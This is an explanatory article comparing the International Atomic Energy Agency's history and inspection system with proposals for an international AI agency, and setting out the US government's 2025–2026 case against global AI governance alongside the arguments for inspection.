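# US opposition to a global AI regulator and the proposals for an agency modelled on the IAEA

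## What the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and what an AI version would mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with 180 member states. It promotes civilian nuclear technology for power generation, medicine and farming, and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, company leaders, UN officials and researchers have proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The US government rejects any such body. In its view, each country should make its own rules for AI and build its own capacity to understand and use the technology.

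The IAEA is less of a global regulator than the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests. It does not license power reactors, it cannot force a state to disarm, and it inspects Japan far more thoroughly than it inspects the United States or China. The United States first proposed a much stronger agency but failed to get it.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts this history for its lessons for AI. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspections would not be enough. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's supply of bomb-making raw materials, run every activity with a military application,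 and license and inspect the civilian plants that states kept.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harder version on 14 June 1946. According to the US Department of Energy, his one major change was to enforcement. He wanted violators to face certain punishment that no Security Council veto could stop. He also returned mining and refining to private industry and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States wanted assurance that nobody else could build a bomb before it gave up its own, and Baruch set no date for doing so. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn partway through, having given up very little. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all states would ban atomic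 weapons and destroy them within three months. His proposal kept the veto.

In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Better drafting would probably not have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of that year the US administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, much like the Soviets. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

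The Soviet Union tested that bomb in August 1949. The test removed most of the Baruch Plan's technical basis, as NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) points out, but the United States kept pressing for the plan. President Truman did not appoint a panel to look for another approach until April 1952, again with Oppenheimer as chair.

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. He asked for much less than Baruch had. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other material from their stockpiles to the agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. Countries would not have to disarm first or give up their mines. Washington saw this as a way around the disarmament stalemate, since a joint civilian project could go ahead without an agreement on weapons.

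Even this modest scheme took three years and eight months from the speech to take effect. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* describes how American diplomats negotiated first with Moscow and then with a wider group. According to the IAEA's chronology (2016), a conference approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, almost twelve years after Hiroshima.

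The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed eleven years later, in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its compliance. The United States had a clear interest in the treaty, which would keep the number of nuclear powers at five, including itself.

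### Help in return for inspection

Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) wrote in *Atoms for Peace*, before the agency opened, that it was unique among international organisations, first of all because it both promoted a technology and policed it. The Statute of the IAEA deliberately links the two. A state that wants help with a civilian project can ask the agency for nuclear material, equipment or expertise. In exchange, it promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. If the state cheats and does not correct the violation, the agency can stop the help and take the material back.

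In that original design, the agency mostly inspected nuclear material and equipment that a country had received from outside suppliers. A country that built its own reactor and used its own uranium had no obligations to the agency unless it asked for safeguards, the IAEA's term for its system of declarations, accounting, inspections, cameras and seals. The NPT changed this by requiring non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, whoever supplied it.

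The agency's help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology still matters. Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, told Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, that the agency's peaceful and policing missions have always been "on the same footing". Twenty countries joined in the past decade, which the agency's director general credits to the appeal of applications such as cancer treatment.

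All members meet once a year in a General Conference, with one vote each. A 35-member Board of Governors holds most of the power. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and by region, and the Conference elects the other 22. The Board decides by simple majority, except on the budget, which needs two-thirds, and no member has a veto.

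### How safeguards work

A state first tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has, in what form and where, and gives it the design of each nuclear facility. The agency then audits the accounts by checking whether the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, matches what is there now.

Inspectors then visit the site and compare the building with the design that the state submitted, to make sure that the design is complete and that nobody has misused the plant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* calls this check design information verification. Inspectors also count items, measure material and take samples. Some visits are unannounced. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, radiation monitors and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a container or a piece of equipment.

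The accounts never balance exactly, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. So the agency uses a figure called the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. The official definition, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up at least 20 per cent of such uranium. Both figures allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not critical masses (the least that will sustain a chain reaction).

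The IAEA (2026) also sets a time goal, which is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. A store holding 100 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form contains four significant quantities, and the agency has to check it often enough to notice within a month if any one of them goes missing. The numbers are less scientific than they look. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and they later went into the agency's official glossary.

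A state can keep perfect records of the material it has declared and still run an undeclared plant. The Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement, addresses that gap by giving inspectors access to more places than the ordinary safeguards agreement does. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had the protocol in force.

The protocol affects how much the agency can conclude each year. For a state with only the ordinary agreement, it can report at most that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. To report that *all* the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which the agency calls the broader conclusion, it needs the protocol and usually years of evaluation. An EU statement to the *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* said that 75 states had that conclusion for 2025 and that evaluation was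 still under way for 63 more. So the IAEA gives its strongest assurance for about two in five of the states where it works. The five recognised nuclear powers are largely outside this system. They place only selected facilities under safeguards, and India, Israel and Pakistan place only specified items under them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

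Inspectors report any violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Harsher measures, such as sanctions or force, are left to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers of the NPT each hold a veto. The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish therefore still applies at this later stage. The agency also cannot force a state to give it access, and the IAEA (2026) has said that without declarations and access it cannot rule out diversion in Iran.

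### What the work costs

According to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026), the agency's inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. The agency also kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running that year, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

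It does this on a fairly small budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets regular spending for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The total is the same as in 2025, and so a cut after inflation. The agency employs about 2,500 people. In 2022 the IAEA counted around 870 staff in its safeguards department, including a core of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field. They covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Higher figures for inspectors circulate, but they seem to include most of the department.

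The IAEA's funding is less secure than its budget suggests. According to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, the United States and China are together responsible for 45 per cent of the annual dues, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. The EU put the unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. The only penalty for late payment is that a member loses its vote once it is two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying. An AI agency that divided its dues the same way would depend on the same two countries, which are also the two leading AI powers.

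### Four meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 is now far behind the frontier. Developers train these models by running huge amounts of arithmetic over data on specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute, and is measured in arithmetic operations or chips. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. It serves roughly the same purpose as the significant quantity for nuclear material, except that physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb and there is no comparable minimum for the compute in a dangerous model.

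The nuclear comparison became common in the spring of 2023. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) list Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among its proponents. Several nuclear specialists advised against copying the nuclear model too closely. Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA as one of the most effective international organisations, though they concede that twelve years would be too long to wait for an AI equivalent. An international agency could do at least four separate jobs, and much of the disagreement arose because people used the same name for different ones.

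An AI agency could assess the science. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments and regulates nobody. France and Canada apparently had something similar in mind for the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted on a clause in its terms of reference that kept it from "developing high-level AI norms or policy". For at least three years, the partnership's steering committee read the clause so broadly that its experts could not study AI governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts and writes with evident frustration, but the episode does suggest that even a body with no powers can run into American objections. She and Backovsky also doubt the comparison with climate, because what AI is like depends a good deal on how people govern it, whereas governments cannot change the laws the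 climate follows.

Setting standards goes a step further. For AI, these might cover the tests a developer should run before releasing a model, or the incidents it should report. The IAEA writes safety standards for nuclear plants, but under its Statute they apply only to the agency's own operations, to projects it assists, and where a state asks for them to apply. Many states adopt them voluntarily, and national regulators license the plants. An AI organisation could stop at this point and be an advisory body, sharing evidence, methods and training without the power to inspect or make binding rules.

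An inspection agency, by contrast, could require states to declare their large data centres, their stocks of advanced chips or their training runs above a compute threshold, and then check those declarations on site. Of the four jobs, this is the closest to what the IAEA is famous for, although it is disputed how well the nuclear tools would carry over. IAEA inspectors check whether states are keeping commitments they made in the NPT and in their safeguards agreements. No treaty contains a comparable commitment about frontier AI, so anyone proposing AI inspections would also have to propose a treaty that creates one.

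The last power is to license or forbid AI systems. A developer might need an international permit to train or release a model, or states might ban some kinds of system outright. The IAEA is a poor precedent for this because it has no general power to refuse a country a reactor. It can approve a facility's design only in a project it helps with, and only to ensure that the plant will serve no military purpose, meets safety standards and allows proper safeguards. An international agency that approves or blocks frontier models would have more in common with the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have licensed nuclear plants around the world.

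The dispute is sharpest over inspection and licensing. A government can ignore an assessment or adopt a standard on its own terms, but inspection would bring foreign officials into data centres, and licensing would let an outside body refuse permission. Both would fall mainly on private companies, whereas in the 1940s and 1950s, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, states owned and paid for nuclear technology. They add that AI is already in commercial use around the world, while nobody yet knew then what atomic energy would be worth. These differences weaken the bargain available to the IAEA in 1957, when it could offer reactors and fuel to countries that had no easy way to get them and ask for inspection in return. It is less clear what an AI agency could offer the United States, which already has the technology and would have the most to open to inspection.

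## The United States' case against a global AI regulator

Until January 2025, the US government took part in most international work on AI and led some of it. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with China and more than two dozen other countries. In March 2024 it put forward the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. That September it joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, in which UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), President Biden's national security adviser said the country had to compete vigorously and mobilise partners on challenges "that no one country can solve on its own".

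All of these agreements were non-binding, and none provided for inspections. Neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration proposed an inspection agency. They disagree mainly about weaker measures such as international panels, summits and declarations, which the Biden administration considered worthwhile and the second Trump administration suspects lead to control.

### From Paris to New Delhi

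Vice President JD Vance presented the new US approach at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, criticises too many international efforts on AI for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or for coming under the influence of Chinese companies. It recommends that American diplomats stay in these bodies and argue for approaches that favour innovation. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the plan to Asia-Pacific ministers in South Korea. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios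 at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) described the aim as leading in AI and being "the global partner of choice".

Kratsios was blunter at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly had created the panel and dialogue promised in the compact. He said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also listed existential risk, in scare quotes, among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

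A month later American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) also calls for holding violators of nuclear non-proliferation agreements to account, and predicts that AI will increase confidence in arms control. So the government did not object to verified treaties in general, only to putting AI under one.

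The United States stated its position most fully in a speech at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said, adding that the administration had already said so many times. He complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in international forums and named the UN's new dialogue as an example. He also said the world had abandoned nuclear power, a source of abundance, for decades, and that it should avoid the same mistake with AI. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" consider the same history a success because few countries acquired the bomb.

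In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, used the term "innovation sovereignty" for the approach the US favours. He was speaking in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he contrasted innovation sovereignty with digital sovereignty, in which a country tries to build and control every layer of its own technology. A country with innovation sovereignty would specialise, work with trusted partners and contribute to the next breakthrough. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "myth" of global governance developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China has promoted.

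In these speeches, sovereignty means freedom from international rules, not independence from American suppliers. Kratsios said in Delhi that a sovereign AI capability begins with adopting the best available components, most of which, in his account, are American. This is a reasonable offer to a country that could never build its own chips, but that country would still depend on the United States, whose government could later restrict sales.

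### What the G20 was asked for, and what it agreed

The United States used its 2026 presidency of the G20 to seek wider support. On 1 September, as ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to establish any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, called the argument procedural because the Americans were less interested in particular rules than in preventing the creation of bodies that could write them. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety.

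At the same meeting, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster, according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Sacks was warning governments against an equivalent body, national or international, that would approve AI models before release.

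The next day the ministers adopted by consensus a joint statement and the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which cover new technologies in general and do not mention AI by name. The principles include several American themes. Under these, governments should apply existing rules sector by sector where they can, write new rules only to fill gaps, and weigh the downsides of adopting a technology late or never. Members should also develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies".

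Neither the principles nor the ministers' longer statement (G20, 2026) contains the requested commitment to create no new bodies. The sentence on sovereignty allows for "engagement in international discussions", and the principles also endorse voluntary cooperation, capacity building and the sharing of best practice. China agreed to both texts, but its vice-minister of commerce used the same meeting to call for a global system of AI governance and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The unity was real but shallow, because a government can sign these texts whether it supports or opposes a UN agency.

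At the UN General Assembly three weeks later, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. He also asked people to call AI "super intelligence", and the administration has since used that name for all AI, including systems far below human ability in most respects. Several heads of American AI companies had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, and earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

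Kratsios answered both ideas at the Security Council on 23 September. He said there was no case for pausing development or limiting it through new global structures, and that international dialogue must not drift into global governance. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* also reports that he advised countries to build their own capacity to understand and use the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought the US was isolated at the UN. The American position does have some support, though. In June, Landau had claimed more than 20 supporters for the State Department's AI Opportunity initiative, which favours light regulation, but supporting that is much easier than promising never to join an AI agency.

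Trump repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A pre-summit publication, Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists support for "super intelligence" among the themes. On 4 December Russia's G20 envoy said the draft declaration was at an advanced stage but members still disagreed on some sections. Trade was the only one he named in the remarks reported in RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). If the leaders go no further than their ministers did, the declaration will mention sovereignty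 but will not forbid an agency.

### Laws from people whom voters can remove

American officials combine several arguments in these speeches. The oldest is about consent. Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would make laws for the American people, and that other countries should do the same for theirs.

A regulator has discretion over what counts as a dangerous model, how much evidence is enough and which company to investigate first. If a national regulator decides badly, a court can overrule it, the legislature can rewrite its mandate and voters can replace the legislature. The head of an international agency answers to a board of governments, some of them unelected. An AI board that voted as the IAEA's does, without vetoes, could outvote the United States on a question that mainly affects American companies, and American voters would have no recourse.

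That objection is serious for an agency that writes its own rules or licenses models, but weaker for a treaty with fixed obligations, such as declaring large data centres and admitting inspectors. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, so an inspection agency created by one would start with the approval of elected representatives. Under American law, Congress could later override the treaty by statute. The drafters could also require fresh consent for any new power.

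People outside the United States have a consent problem too, because they cannot vote for Congress. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live outside the United States. At the Security Council in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the effects of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power", according to the United Nations summary. Kratsios would reply that Sierra Leone should pass its own laws. It can, but it has little leverage over a developer in California that may have no office or staff in Freetown.

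Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, responded to the 2025 speech by calling it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into the regulation of AI. Regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", he said in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report, and the UN's mechanisms would provide platforms for cooperation.

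Gill was right about the existing institutions, since a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting cannot regulate anybody. But Secretary-General Guterres had asked for more. The United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records him welcoming the two new bodies and calling for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Much of that passage concerns military AI, a narrower subject than the one Kratsios was worried about. Even so, his fear that dialogue could drift into governance was a fair reading of what some of its sponsors hoped for.

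### Different countries, different uses

Kratsios also argues that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. Many of an AI system's risks depend on where it is used. The same model might read chest X-rays in a rural clinic, screen loan applications and write advertising copy. A health regulator already understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do and has the power to act on it, while a central AI office would need to learn medicine, banking and advertising. Countries also differ, and one with very few radiologists may sensibly accept an error rate that a country with plenty of them would refuse.

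The G20 ministers accepted this reasoning when they endorsed existing sectoral rules for the expertise and understanding of context behind them. It is a good argument against a single global rulebook for the use of AI, but few advocates of an AI agency are asking for one. They are concerned about the handful of frontier models that developers train once and then offer almost everywhere. If such a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the danger varies little with local custom, and no health or banking regulator is responsible for it.

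Countries can belong to the IAEA without agreeing on energy policy. Slovakia gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors and Austria refuses to run any, yet both accept the same accounting for nuclear material. An AI agency could similarly examine one narrow matter and leave the use of AI in hospitals, banks and schools to national regulators.

American officials do not consistently oppose uniformity. In New Delhi, Kratsios promised an AI ecosystem that would work with local technology and languages "rather than imposing global standards". In an earlier public talk, reported in GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*, he had presented exports of American AI as a way for countries to speak the same language in regulating the technology. Exporting products does differ from imposing standards, because customers can decline a product more easily than they can disobey a law. But the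 argument for local choice is not sufficient on its own when the government making it also hopes that everyone will use its own country's technology.

### Delay, and what it costs

Sacks argued that an approval process would slow innovation in AI. He told the G20 session that new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He predicted a queue like the one at the Department of Motor Vehicles, an American office known for long waits. He credited Silicon Valley's growth to "permissionless innovation" and said the young founders of Google and Meta might never have got through an approval process in Washington. He preferred to regulate a product after it has succeeded, when its effects are clearer.

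The strongest version of this argument is that the harm from regulatory delay goes unnoticed. The press can find the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous product, but people who would have benefited from a delayed product never find out. Officials therefore have a constant incentive to be too cautious, and an international agency would be under even less pressure to act quickly because it would have no patients or workers of its own.

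Sacks was attacking licensing. He said in the same session that governments could consider additional transparency requirements, disclosures and audits, and an inspection agency would rely on similar tools. The nuclear comparison from New Delhi has a similar weakness, because the IAEA promotes power reactors and does not license them. Regulation may have contributed to the long stagnation of nuclear power, but national regulators and national politics had far more to do with it than IAEA inspectors. Waiting until a product's effects are clear is sensible for a social network but risky for a model that could do great damage the first time somebody misuses it.

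Economists have measured what some regulations cost. The best-known example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that GDPR reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have become popular. The estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. It also relies heavily on comparing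 the market before and after the law took effect, since developers sell apps worldwide and few were unaffected by the law.

GDPR also seems to have helped the largest firms, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside vendors for advertising, analytics and similar services when serving EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, above all Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018 most of the overall effect had faded, though it lasted among advertising vendors. The initial rise in concentration fits Kratsios's warning in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents".

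The closest evidence on an "FDA for AI" comes from the FDA. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied approvals of high-risk medical devices and found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the agency waited 34 per cent longer than those that followed, or about 7.2 months. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Waits became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines. At the pace Sacks described, a developer would release three or four models in 7.2 months, and a new frontier model, like the first device of its type, would often have no settled test to pass. So the worry about licensing is well founded, but Stern's result also suggests that publishing the criteria before anyone applies would partly address it.

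Thresholds can themselves discourage innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour rules that become much heavier once a firm reaches 50 employees. Firms just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have brought them under the heavier rules. They estimated the loss at 5.7 per cent of all innovation in the economy. A compute threshold could have the same effect on AI developers, some of whom might keep a training run just below it or split the run up.

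These numbers are hard to apply to a body that inspects only a few developers. GDPR applied to a huge number of firms, including one-person app makers who, unlike frontier developers, could not afford a lawyer. Sacks put this year's investment in American AI infrastructure at about $800 billion, and the IAEA's yearly budget for nuclear verification is less than a thousandth of that. An AI agency could cost ten times as much as the IAEA's verification work without altering anyone's investment plans. It also would not discourage a start-up that never came near the threshold, so the main mechanism in the app study would hardly operate.

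Inspections could also cause long delays, if a developer has to wait for inspectors before it can train or release a model, and serious losses of trade secrets. None of the four studies measured either effect for an agency that inspects but does not approve. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, so a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover more and smaller firms unless somebody kept raising it. Together, the studies support the American case against licensing and against broad rules for everyone who builds with AI, but they are weak evidence against inspecting a few of the largest developers.

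### Rivals, incumbents and central control

The United States has more to lose from international inspection than any other country. Its companies build most of the leading models, so an agency that inspected frontier AI would mainly inspect American companies. Inspectors from many countries might learn where the largest clusters of chips are, how developers use them and perhaps how the models work. A limit on training would give competitors time to catch up, and if a rival cheated, the limit would restrain only those who complied. Hürriyet Daily News notes that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

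There is some evidence for the suspicion. After Kratsios spoke at the Security Council in 2025, China's vice foreign minister said that Beijing supported the UN "playing a central role in AI governance". The *AI Action Plan* charged that Chinese companies had influenced international work on AI, including on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An agency could also be dangerous without Chinese influence. Many advocates of AI safety share the worry in Kratsios's phrase about tyranny and conquest, that whoever controls the most powerful systems, or the permits for them, controls much else.

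An agency's treaty would determine whether it held back the leading country in AI. The nuclear treaties favoured the United States, which kept its weapons while inspectors went mainly to other countries. An AI treaty could also protect American interests through a veto or weighted votes, but each such privilege would give other countries less reason to join.

Staying away also risks capture, because the United States cannot stop other governments from founding an organisation, and they will write the rules without it if it refuses to take part. The *Action Plan* gives the same reason for keeping American diplomats in international bodies. Refusing to build anything new is hard to reconcile with that advice, particularly when China has its own organisation to offer.

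Companies, like governments, can capture a policy. Vance warned in Paris that when a large AI company asks for safety rules, governments should find out whether the rules would serve the public or the company. The US government should apply the same test when a company asks for no rules. A Reuters report carried in TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範* noted that the American aims at the G20 broadly matched those of the largest AI firms, nearly all of them American, which want less regulation or to help shape it. This overlap does not make the policy wrong, and the heads of several of these firms were asking for a coordinated slowdown that same month.

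### What the United States still does abroad

The US government opposes a global AI regulator but promotes American AI abroad. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced programmes to support exports of the American "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that work together. The US International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would help developing countries pay for it. A new Tech Prosperity Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help public services use AI. A National Champions Initiative would bring partner countries' own companies into the stack.

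Some of this work is multilateral. The financing includes a new World Bank fund, and the G20 texts that Washington negotiated support international technical standards. The government has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and wants industry to lead it. The United States offered in the disarmament committee to "engage with countries to foster innovation", and it talks directly to China about AI.

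American officials therefore accept loans, training, voluntary standards and talks between governments, but refuse binding global rules, international limits on development and any agency with power over American companies. Their position on an advisory body is less clear. The principles adopted in Chapel Hill encourage countries to share best practice voluntarily, and a small permanent staff could help them do this better than an occasional meeting of ministers. But the White House asked the G20 for no new AI governance institutions, and its officials have not explained whether that rules out a body with no power to regulate or inspect.

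## The case for an international AI agency with powers of inspection

The best-known call for AI inspectors came from OpenAI, an American company. On 22 May 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called "Governance of superintelligence", by which they meant AI far beyond human ability. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" eventually. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released and secured their models. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

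Three weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one. In July he raised the idea again at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China told the meeting that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and mentioned the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the climate panel as possible models. The IAEA inspects, ICAO mainly sets standards and the climate panel reviews research, so he left open what the new body would do.

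An expert group that Guterres appointed later that year published its final report in September 2024. The report proposed the scientific panel and the dialogue that the UN has since set up. It did not recommend an agency, but said governments might have to consider an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

### What the company leaders want now

OpenAI still wants an international body, but it now says more about who should lead it than about inspection. In May 2026 the company backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman described such a body in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a forum that would set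 standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and share the technology with those who follow its rules.

In the United States, OpenAI asks for binding law. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. The company also wants the leading developers to agree on safety principles, which OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares to the way societies arrived at building codes and fire standards.

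Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for a stronger power, to block or reverse the release of AI models, but would give it to governments. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the plan he published in June. Independent assessors would test every model above a compute threshold, and the state could use this power if they found an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei wrote that the evidence had become undeniable in the preceding months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security weaknesses had, in his view, proved that AI models were tools of global strategic importance.

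### What the Security Council heard in September 2026

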